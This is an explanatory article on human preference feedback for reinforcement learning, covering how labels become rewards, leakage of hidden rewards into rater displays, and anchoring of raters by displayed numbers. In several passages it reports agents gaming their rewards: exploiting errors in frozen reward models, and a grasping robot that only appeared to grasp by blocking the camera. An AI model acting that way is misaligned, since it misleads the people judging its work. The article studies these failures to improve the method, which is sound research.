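# Anchoring and leakage in human preference feedback for reinforcement learning

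## What does a rater see, and how does a label become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings of the program at work and marks the better one. From hundreds or thousands of marks, a second program estimates what the person wants, and the first program trains on that estimate. The procedure assumes that the marks reflect the behaviour in the recordings, but other things on the labelling screen can change them. A number beside a recording may influence the rater's judgement more than it justifies as evidence, which psychologists call anchoring. The number may also give the rater information about a scoring rule that the experimenters meant to keep out of the training, which is leakage.

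### Agents, rewards and episodes

The learning program is the *agent*. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*, which leads to a new state. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent also receives a *reward* at each step, a number from a function that a designer wrote beforehand. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for picking actions, to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards. (Many systems count later rewards for less; the formulas here leave that out.) Some tasks break naturally into *episodes*, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*). A *segment* is a run of consecutive steps from one episode, and raters usually see it as a video clip.

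The reward function has to state the goal, and for many goals nobody knows how to do that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition can reward behaviour that doesn't achieve the goal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Earlier research found that even practitioners struggled to design a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty, a small artificial world. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used the same world in a study where eleven practitioners chose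 between reward functions.

Instead of judging attempts at a task, people could demonstrate it, but few can steer a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body, even though they can recognise a good attempt. They could also score each attempt, say out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons also made better training data on simulated robot tasks. A model that learned to predict which of two clips had more reward did much better than one that learned to predict each clip's total reward, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale.

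### A labelling screen

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues saw two clips on a web page, each one to two seconds long. Their instructions were to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge each clip only by the events they saw in it. They used the arrow keys to answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

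A short guide for each task defined "better". For Hopper, a simulated jumping robot, contractors were to compare movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For the Atari video games, contractors first played the game for five minutes. They were told to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, so extra lives or a more advanced level did not make a clip better. They were to treat a clip that began after the agent's death as average play.

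Christiano and colleagues compromised on clip length. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, while longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. They looked for the shortest length at which the time needed to rate a clip depended mainly on how long it took to watch.

Recent studies keep the two-clip layout but vary the answers raters can give. In *PAWS* (2026), ten labellers watched pairs of robot videos side by side and had to choose one. The raters in *STAIR* (2025), who were its authors, could also mark two one-second clips as indistinguishable. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), raters give a separate verdict on each of several qualities, and for some tasks they name the qualities themselves.

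### From label to reward

The software discards "can't tell" answers and stores each remaining answer as a pair of numbers, $\mu$, alongside the two segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. A vote for the first segment becomes (1, 0), a vote for the second (0, 1) and a tie (0.5, 0.5). A *reward model*, typically a neural network, then assigns an estimated reward $\hat r$ to every step of every segment.

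To learn from votes, the reward model needs a rule that connects its estimates to the probability of each vote. Such a rule is a *preference model*. The usual choice goes back to a 1952 article by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1}\hat r-\sum_{\sigma_2}\hat r\Big), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and each sum runs over the steps of one segment. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. The rule is still standard, and *PrefO2O* (October 2026) starts from it.

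Training then looks for the estimates that make the recorded votes most probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)}\Big(\mu_1\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1)\Big)$$

Suppose the model gives the first clip a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The vote adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose that clip and 1.31 if the rater chose the other, in which case training shifts the estimates towards the second clip. A vote doesn't show which moment in the clip led the rater to choose it. The model has to learn this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others.

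Since only differences between sums enter the formula, votes leave part of the reward undetermined. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that adding the same constant to every step changes no probability when the two segments have equal length. However, it can completely change the best behaviour. An agent that loses 1 per step hurries to the goal, but if 2 is added to every step, it gains 1 per step and stays away from the goal for as long as it can.

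Raters also make mistakes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found error rates of 5 to 10% among their annotators. Like Christiano and colleagues before them, they assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, and so replaced $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. This limits how much a single absurd vote can distort the estimates. But the correction assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't account for errors that consistently lean the same way, as they would if raters tended to favour whichever clip was shown with the higher number.

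A bias of that kind would matter beyond the labelled clips. The agent trains on the estimated reward throughout, and in the 2017 experiments people labelled less than 1% of its interactions with the environment, so the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest. Agents are also good at finding where the extrapolation fails. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained new agents on it, agents in three of the nine games learned to exploit its errors, and the estimated reward rose while the real game score fell. Collecting fresh labels during training largely prevented this, since raters could penalize new exploits as they appeared.

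### Why experiments keep a reward in reserve

The method is meant for tasks without a written reward, but most experiments use tasks that have one so that researchers can measure how well the method works. In an Atari game, for example, they can withhold the score from the learning algorithm, train an agent on labels alone, and then check how many points it makes. This withheld function is called the *hidden reward*. Using hidden rewards, Christiano and colleagues reported that 700 labels per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, and that human labels ranged from half as efficient as perfect labels to equally efficient.

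The perfect labels came from a *scripted teacher*, a program that adds up the hidden reward in each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. Scripted teachers are cheap and fast, and much of the field relies on them. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only scripted teachers. Some scripts include deliberate errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes the B-Pref benchmark, whose simulated teachers have controlled irrationalities. Both kinds of script read the segments directly, without a display, so experiments with them give no information about how a display affects people unless someone writes that effect into the script.

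The hidden reward is a convenient measure of label quality, but it sometimes differs from what raters want. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, raters penalised the character's death in Montezuma's Revenge, although the game deducts no points for it, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about points. A low score on the hidden reward can therefore result from bad labels, or from good labels given by someone with a different goal.

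It also matters who the reward is hidden from. The Atari researchers gave their raters a verbal guide and blacked out the on-screen score. Knox and colleagues hid the reward only from the learning algorithm. They taught their raters the full reward function of a delivery game, in dollar amounts, and let them practise until they knew it.

### Two ways to read the same clips

The Bradley-Terry rule as written above assumes that a rater adds up the reward within each clip. That sum is the segment's *partial return*:

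$$\text{partial return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The sum leaves out where the agent stands when the clip ends. Knox and colleagues proposed a second quantity, *regret*, which measures how much achievable reward the agent's decisions gave up. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best total that an agent can still earn from state $s$. If actions always have predictable results, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\text{partial return}(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

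A segment with no mistakes has zero regret, and each mistake adds to it. The regret preference model puts regret into the same logistic rule with the sign reversed, so it predicts that raters are more likely to choose the segment with less regret.

Suppose a delivery van drives on a grid. This example borrows its scoring rules from an illustration in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Each move scores −1, a coin gives 1, and the goal gives 50 and ends the episode. The best achievable total from a cell $d$ moves away from the goal is therefore $50-d$, if no coin lies along the way. Two three-move segments start 5 moves from the goal. In segment A, the van steps away from the goal, steps further away onto a coin, and steps back off it, ending 6 moves from the goal. In segment B, it drives straight towards the goal and ends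 2 moves short.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total from the start | 45 | 45 |
| Best total from the end | 44 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 44) = 3 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

A is ahead by 1 on partial return, which gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a rater chooses A. But B is ahead by 3 on regret, which gives a predicted probability of 0.95 that a rater chooses B. A's first step has a regret of 2 because the van must later retrace it. The second has a regret of 1 because the coin offsets part of the detour, and the third has none because it heads back towards the goal.

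Suppose the rater votes for B and the algorithm assumes partial return. Even if the reward model already has the true scoring rules, the vote adds 1.31 to its loss, and the model can reduce that loss only by valuing B's moves more highly than A's. After enough such votes, the estimated reward will give the van points for getting closer, which the true rules never do. If the algorithm assumes regret instead, the same vote adds only 0.05 to the loss, so it does little to move the model away from the true rules.

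Cutting episodes into clips causes the conflict between the two models. When two complete episodes have the same start and predictable results, the models agree because no reward remains to be earned at the end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole episodes partly for this reason, although this makes it harder to tell which step deserved the credit.

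When outcomes depend partly on chance, a more general form of regret compares $V^*(s_t)$ at each step with $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ and then acts optimally. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it still counts as a mistake under regret if the odds were poor.

### What else the screen can carry

Anything on the screen besides the two clips can favour one of these readings or introduce a consideration that belongs to neither. A running score, like those in most video games, would be −2 for A and −3 for B when the clips stop. The labelling software could also show each clip's total hidden reward beside it. If it showed regret, the figures would be 3 and 0, which would favour B instead of A. A rater given a written summary might read that the first van collected a coin and finished 6 moves from the goal, and would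 then have to decide how to weigh those facts.

The episodes a rater has already seen may also affect the next label. A rater who has just watched a van hit a sheep, which carries a penalty of 50 in the delivery game, may be more forgiving of a detour for a coin than one who has just watched a flawless delivery. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some raters which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others which one reflected "better decision-making"; the first wording favors A and the second favors B. Instructions to raters can also affect how the trained agent behaves. For Ant, a simulated walking robot, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to look first at whether it was standing upright. The contractors' labels trained a clearly better agent than the scripted teacher's labels did, apparently because of that instruction.

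## When does information on the screen count as leakage?

The term leakage comes from machine learning, where it is a common reason researchers overestimate how well a model predicts. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity to predict) that the model should not have. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a study that tried to predict which patients had high blood pressure from data that included whether they took drugs for it. That information makes the prediction trivial, but it doesn't help with a new patient who has no prescription yet.

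Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in studies of civil war prediction, complex models lost their apparent advantage over logistic regression, a decades-old method. They sort leakage into eight types. The drug example belongs to the type they call illegitimate features, which they don't subdivide because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem. They ask researchers to state which features suit the task and explain why.

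In preference learning, the target is the hidden reward, and experiments test the claim that people can teach an agent a task for which nobody has written a reward. A game score on the screen counts as leakage because it makes the test easier and the tasks that motivate the method don't have one.

### Why the recorded behaviour is the wrong yardstick

A displayed return gives the rater new information, because the rater has no reward function and sees only part of the segment's record of states and actions. Leakage therefore shouldn't be defined as information about the reward beyond what is in the full record. Under that definition, a displayed return would not count as leakage, since anyone with the record and the reward function can calculate it.

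Suppose that a rater who doesn't know the scoring rules watches the two van segments described earlier, with −2 beside segment A and −3 beside segment B. Segment B consists of three plain moves, so a move must cost 1. Segment A has three moves and a coin, so the coin must be worth 1. Two numbers have given away two of the rules. In general, if the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ kinds of event, then

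$$\text{partial return}(\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,n_i(\sigma)$$

where $n_i(\sigma)$ counts the events of kind $i$ in the segment and $w_i$ is the reward for each. Every displayed return is one linear equation in the weights, and $k$ segments with linearly independent counts determine them all. A preference label carries much less. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a comparison of rewards 10 and 11 produces the same label as a comparison of 10 and 100.

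Not everything shown to raters beyond the raw video is leakage. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. These lines don't count as leakage because they helped raters see what had happened, and a team without a reward function could have drawn them.

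The better test is whether a rater could perceive or know the information in the same task if nobody had written a reward. Information about the hidden reward that fails this test is leakage if it reaches a rater or a learning program. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply much the same standard to their own display of return and regret. They call the display a proof of concept because it needs the reward function, which isn't available when collecting real preferences.

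Instructions are harder to classify. Christiano and colleagues told contractors that the Swimmer robot should move right as fast as possible, and that in Seaquest, a submarine game, the player should shoot fish and enemy submarines, pick up divers and not run out of air. Both guides come close to describing the hidden reward. But a person who wanted a robot to swim to the right would tell the raters so even without a reward formula, so such a guide need not leak anything, whereas a list of point values would. The five minutes contractors spent playing before they labelled Atari clips are less clearly free of leakage, because Atari games display a score and the contractors presumably saw which events earned points.

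Leakage can make labels more accurate. A rater who can read the score will probably agree with the hidden reward more often, and the experiment will then overstate how well people can teach the task without seeing the score.

### Three receivers

A score on the screen can influence the rater directly, but the reward model can also learn to rely on it when the rater ignores it. Suppose raters of a submarine game watch only the submarine and vote for clips in which it sinks an enemy. The score changes whenever an enemy sinks, so the votes don't show whether the raters liked the sinking or the new digits. The digits may be easier for a neural network to pick out because they always appear in the same place.

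Even without labels, the agent can learn from when episodes end. A reward model that has learned nothing might give a reward of 1 for every step. If a walking robot's episode stops when it falls, a robot that falls at step 20 collects 20, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000. The agent therefore learns to balance, and an experimenter may credit the raters' feedback. If the model gave −1 per step instead, the agent would learn to fall at once. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps whether or not the robot falls, falling and balancing earn the same total, so the agent learns neither.

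Christiano and colleagues guarded against both routes. In all seven Atari games, they replaced the score area with a constant black background, since a program could otherwise infer the reward from it. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. They don't explain these two choices, but the ship count presumably changes when the agent shoots a ship. Ibarz and colleagues note that Enduro awards points continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so the speedometer almost directly shows the current reward.

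Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes. The standard versions of their robot tasks stop when certain measurements leave a set range, such as when the robot falls over. They replaced this rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for a lost life and for the end of an episode, so the agent experienced one continuous episode even though the game still reset. When a scripted teacher gave the labels, the researchers counted the end of an episode as a penalty in every game except Pong.

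They also dropped a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, but for a different reason. Raters can't see torque in a video, so even careful labels would have scored badly against a hidden reward that depended on it. The researchers could have shown a torque reading on the screen instead. The reading wouldn't be leakage in itself, because any laboratory can install a sensor, but choosing to show torque rather than some other measurement hints that torque matters.

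These precautions can make agents perform worse. Ibarz and colleagues adopted the black background and the continuous episodes, and their Seaquest agents never learned to surface for air. Surfacing would have avoided the small penalty for the end of a game, but it took time that the agents could spend shooting. They averaged 500 points, against 12,400 for an agent trained on the true reward, partly because they didn't surface and partly because the labels didn't show how much more some events were worth than others. Blanking the score also caused failures, because the agents started from recordings of an expert player and the black patch in the recordings differed slightly from the one in the agents' own frames. This mismatch cut scores to zero in the games that relied most on the recordings.

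### Did the raters see the score?

Christiano and colleagues list the black background among their changes to the environment but don't say whether the contractors' clips also had it. Ibarz and colleagues describe theirs the same way. The code project *learning from human preferences*, a public reproduction of the 2017 method, sends the same clips to the rater's window and the reward model, so a mask on those clips would apply to what both receive. But its programmer wrote it independently, and the original software may have worked differently.

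The answer matters because clips are short. The change in a visible score between the first and last frames is the partial return, which a rater could read off without watching the game. The results give some indirect evidence that raters didn't do this. Christiano and colleagues found that in most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as a set of scripted labels 40% smaller. In the study by Ibarz and colleagues, raters penalised deaths that cost no points. Raters who copied the score would have matched the scripted labels and would not have penalised those deaths, although some could still have glanced at the score occasionally.

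### What a reward model does with a visible score

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested whether reward models use the score display. They trained neural networks to predict the true reward at each step from the latest four frames. The reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. They then blurred one region of the picture at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed.

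The prediction depended most on the ball in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break blocks, and most on the score display in Seaquest. This is because Seaquest updates its score in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels have changed, not read the digits. Breakout doesn't update its score until one step after the reward.

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the picture without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They also trained agents for 10 million steps with and without the score, using either the true reward or the learned one, and measured their true return.

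| Game and training reward | Score visible | Score removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, true reward | 1,746 | 934 |
| Seaquest, learned reward | 712 | 540 |
| Breakout, true reward | 360 | 259 |
| Breakout, learned reward | 142 | 90 |

The noisy Seaquest model could still train an agent that played better than random. Without the score, returns also fell for agents trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display, so the loss of a leaked score can't explain the whole drop. In Seaquest, the learned reward achieved 58% of the true reward's return without the score, up from 41% with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward model will use a visible score, but much weaker evidence about how much this harms the agent. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari games.

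This experiment used no human labels, and Breakout's protection, a score display that updates one step late, may not carry over to preference labels. A model that predicts each step's reward gains nothing from the late display, but a model trained on preferences only has to get each clip's total right. The Atari clips in the 2017 experiments lasted 25 steps, and a one-step delay moves a score change out of the clip only when the point is scored on the last step. A preference-trained model could probably learn to use Breakout's score too.

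Masking also removes only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. Michaud and colleagues trained another model on a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The model seemed to reward the absence of a visible goal block instead, which produced the same rewards on the training data. When they deleted the block from the picture, the model gave a reward close to 1.

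### Scripted teachers and human raters

Experimenters deliberately give a scripted teacher access to the entire hidden reward. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the true reward indirectly available to the agent.

Scripted labels are useful for comparing algorithms because they rule out mistaken raters and raters with a different goal. If an agent trained on them scores badly, either the reward model failed to fit the labels or the agent failed to maximise the estimated reward. Researchers can also use scripts to test how much raters' mistakes matter. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to scripted labels at the rate they had seen in people, performance dropped only slightly in most games but severely in Montezuma's Revenge.

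In the early Atari experiments, the difference between scripted and human labels varied by game. Christiano and colleagues found that agents learned Enduro better from human labels than from scripted ones, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Each game had only one run with human labels, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

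Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a more systematic comparison. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent learned from 100 labelled pairs per round, and the researchers expressed its return as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the hidden reward.

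| People / script | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Return after the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average return up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average return after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because people and the script judged the same clips, whereas later each agent's behaviour depended on the labels it had already received. People disagreed with the script on a quarter or more of the pairs, yet their labels trained better agents. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ties. The early clips showed mostly aimless movement, and the crowd often called them equal, while the script always picked a winner, however small the difference in reward. Every tie from the crowd therefore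 counted as a mismatch, so the 58% agreement for running doesn't mean that people were close to guessing.

After the last round the order reversed, especially for standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the behaviour is close to the target. Agreement between raters had meanwhile risen from about 0.1 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on a random 100 for standing and walking, and about the same for running.

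Part of the late gap may come from the measure, because the hidden reward used to score the agents was also the scripted teacher's only criterion. A script can rank two upright figures that differ by a fraction of a point, but a person may see too little difference to choose between them. The measure is also imperfect, since the human-trained "walk" agent reached 0.80 on the walking reward even though it was running, with both feet off the ground at times.

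Every rater's screen showed a task description and two videos, with no totals. Adding the script's totals would probably have narrowed the late gap, but only by making the raters act like scripted teachers.

The table below sorts the main kinds of information by receiver. A rater's labels can pass on leaked information, so the entries for the reward model and the agent cover only what they receive directly.

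| Information | Rater | Reward model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the behaviour | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| Lines that show depth | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| Running game score | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| Speedometer in Enduro | Depends: real cars have one, but this one tracks points | Depends, for the same reason | Depends, for the same reason |
| Torque reading | Depends: the choice of sensor may hint at the reward | No leak | No leak |
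| Episode endings | No leak | No leak | Leak, if the ending rule encodes the task |
| Total hidden reward beside the clip | Leak | No leak, unless the number is in the frames | No leak, unless the number is in the frames |
| Written task guide | Depends: a goal is fine, point values are not | No leak | No leak |
| Factual summary of the outcome | Depends: some summaries amount to the reward | No leak | No leak |

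## How can a displayed number pull a judgement, and what does that do to the learned reward?

Two totals shown beside the van's clips can reveal the scoring rules, but a rater who answers in three to five seconds probably won't work them out. The totals can still change the rater's label, because people's judgements tend to move towards a number they have just considered, even when they know it is arbitrary.

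### The anchoring effect

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked the participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose number was 10, and 45 among people whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

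People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little.

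Chapman and Johnson's (2000) review of this research, *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, reserves the word "anchor" for a prominent but uninformative number. If people agree that a number is irrelevant and it still shifts their answers, they can't be using it rationally as evidence. The wheel experiment therefore shows that numbers can pull judgements without being evidence. But a displayed return does carry information about the clip, so the experiment can't show how much of a rater's response to it goes beyond rational use of that information.

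Intending to ignore an anchor does little to prevent its influence. Most participants in Wilson, Houston and colleagues' *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996) denied that the anchor had influenced them when it had, and warning people about it didn't help. Chapman and Johnson had more success by asking people to think of a reason why the anchor might be wrong.

The basic anchoring effect replicates very well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four anchoring questions to 36 samples, and every question produced a significant effect in every sample. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations. But the anchors were true bounds (Chicago has more than 200,000 people, or fewer than 5 million), so some participants may reasonably have treated them as hints. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis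 of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after corrections for publication bias.

### Competing accounts of the mechanism

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards plausible values and stop too early, perhaps at the near edge of the plausible range. But anchors that are already plausible also shift estimates. In a study by Northcraft and Neale, prices between $65,900 and $83,900 shifted estimates for a house listed at $74,900, although any of those prices could have been right. More recently, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reported no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

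According to the selective accessibility account, people who compare something with an anchor look for reasons the anchor could be correct, and those reasons stay in mind when they make their own estimate. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 32 students. For example, some students said whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, then estimated its height or its width. High and low anchors moved the estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when the dimension changed. If the anchor acted only as a number held in memory, the two effects should have been about equal. The groups were tiny, though, and Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, report that another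 central finding of the theory did not hold in their replications.

A third possibility is that the anchor changes how people use the scale. Someone who has just thought about 10% may find 40% large, and so choose a smaller number to express the same belief. If so, considering other numbers on the same scale should interfere with the anchor's effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* describes an experiment that put twelve questions about other values between the anchor and the estimate. The anchor still affected the estimate, but the value considered immediately before the estimate had little effect.

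If a displayed total only distorts how raters use the scale, it might change a score out of ten without changing which clip they prefer, but if it directs their attention, it can change the preference too. There is some evidence that anchors direct attention. Chapman and Johnson found that people spent longer looking at an apartment's good features after a high anchor, and longer on its bad features after a low one. A rater who sees a high total may likewise watch for things that went well.

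### From an estimate to a preference

A choice between two clips differs from the usual anchoring task because the answer isn't a number. In an experiment by Kahneman and Knetsch, people first considered paying either $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. Their mean estimates of what an average resident would contribute were $14 and $36. When the question was instead what percentage of residents would pay $100, the estimates were 24% and 29%, but the difference was not reliable. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found weaker or absent effects when the anchor and the answer are on different dimensions, or when the anchor is random. A number out of ten beside a clip is therefore more likely to anchor a rating out of ten than a left-or-right choice.

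Anchoring also depends on how much attention people pay to the number. Wilson and colleagues found that five pages of calculations with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer incidence, whereas one page didn't. The evidence that numbers people merely happen to see affect their judgements is weak, and the blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that this version of the effect isn't real. A return on a labelling screen falls somewhere in between, because nobody asks the rater to compare the clip with it, but it describes the clip and is in plain view.

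A rater shown two numbers can also see which is larger. Suppose more raters choose segment A once −2 and −3 appear beside the van's clips. They may have taken the totals as good evidence about the task, which could make their labels better than before. They may have anchored on the totals. They may have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't show a number unless they wanted people to use it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Or they may have compared the numbers instead of watching the videos because it took less time.

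These reasons can operate together in one rater. Instructions can weaken the demand effect, and Strack and Mussweiler told participants that the anchors were random partly to make them seem less informative. A vote for A looks the same whatever the reason, so experimenters who want to separate all four reasons need to vary the display.

### Evidence from annotation work

Anchoring experiments usually ask for a few estimates, while raters give hundreds of labels. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, studied a task closer to rating. In 17 experiments, 1,640 online annotators read customer reviews one at a time and scored each writer's attitude from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). The researchers treated a large group's average score as the correct answer. Annotators who had no preparation made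 errors that were 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five.

Toker and colleagues found that annotators who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with very negative ones gave higher scores. They call this anchoring, but it is a contrast effect, because the scores moved away from what came before, whereas estimates in the wheel-of-fortune experiment moved toward the number shown. The annotators also saw no numbers apart from the rating scale, so the study is evidence that context changes labels, not that a displayed score pulls labels toward it.

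Their remedy was to add three calibration reviews at the start and discard the scores for them. They based the rules for choosing these reviews on a statistical model trained on data from earlier annotators. The first review should not be extreme, the second should be very negative, and the third should be near the middle of the scale, with little disagreement among people about the last two. The chosen set reduced the average error on food reviews from 0.58 points to 0.47, while three random reviews reduced it only to 0.54. The same rules reduced the error on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16. The model was weak, correctly classifying annotators as more or less accurate 61% of the time, but the improvement carried over to new reviews.

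This kind of calibration gives raters a sense of the range before they start. It probably wouldn't do much to stop the totals shown beside the clips from influencing them, since every new pair has two new numbers.

### How much weight does the number get?

A simple model makes the consequences easier to follow. The formulas here are illustrations with invented weights, not measurements of real raters. Turner and Schley developed a more elaborate model for measuring anchoring in experimental data. For a rating, suppose that

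$$\text{label}=(1-w)\times\text{own judgement}+w\times\text{anchor}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the displayed number. A rater who would have given 3, sees a 5 and has $w=0.2$ gives $0.8\times3+0.2\times5=3.4$.

This shift may be a reasonable use of the number rather than a bias. Suppose the displayed number is an independent estimate of the same quality, with a typical error of 2 points, while the rater's own typical error is 1 point. If neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives the number a weight of $1^2/(1^2+2^2)=0.2$, so 3.4 is the best answer. Anchoring is any weight the rater gives the number beyond the best weight. For a number from a wheel of fortune, the best weight is zero, so any pull is anchoring.

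If a 5 appears beside every clip, each label becomes 1 plus 0.8 times the rater's own judgement. This shrinks the differences between clips by a fifth but keeps their order. If the numbers differ between clips, they can reverse the order. Clips that the rater would have scored 3 and 3.5 get 3.4 and 3.2 if the numbers beside them are 5 and 2.

A constant $w$ is only an approximation. Chapman and Johnson found that extreme anchors, up to 28 times a lottery's expected value, still influenced the price people put on it, but proportionally less. Researchers also can't safely measure each rater's $w$ in advance and correct for it. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, bases its conclusion on more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

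For a comparison, the displayed numbers can enter the logistic rule directly:

$$P(A)=\mathrm{logistic}\big(\text{own difference}+L\times\text{displayed difference}\big)$$

Both differences are A minus B, and $L$ is the weight on the display relative to the rater's own judgement. A number common to both segments, such as the agent's average return so far, cancels out, so the display has an effect only when its numbers differ between the segments.

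Suppose a rater judges the van by regret but sees the partial returns. Segment A has 3 more regret than B, so the rater's own difference between A and B is −3. The displayed partial returns are −2 for A and −3 for B, a difference of $-2-(-3)=1$. The rater therefore chooses A with probability $\mathrm{logistic}(-3+L)$, where $L$ is the weight on the displayed difference.

| Weight on the display, $L$ | Calculation | $P(A)$ |
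|---|---|---|
| 0 | logistic(−3) | 0.05 |
| 2 | logistic(−1) | 0.27 |
| 4 | logistic(1) | 0.73 |

At $L=4$, the rater chooses A as often as someone who judges by partial return alone, despite still noticing that A's driving was worse.

### What the reward model learns

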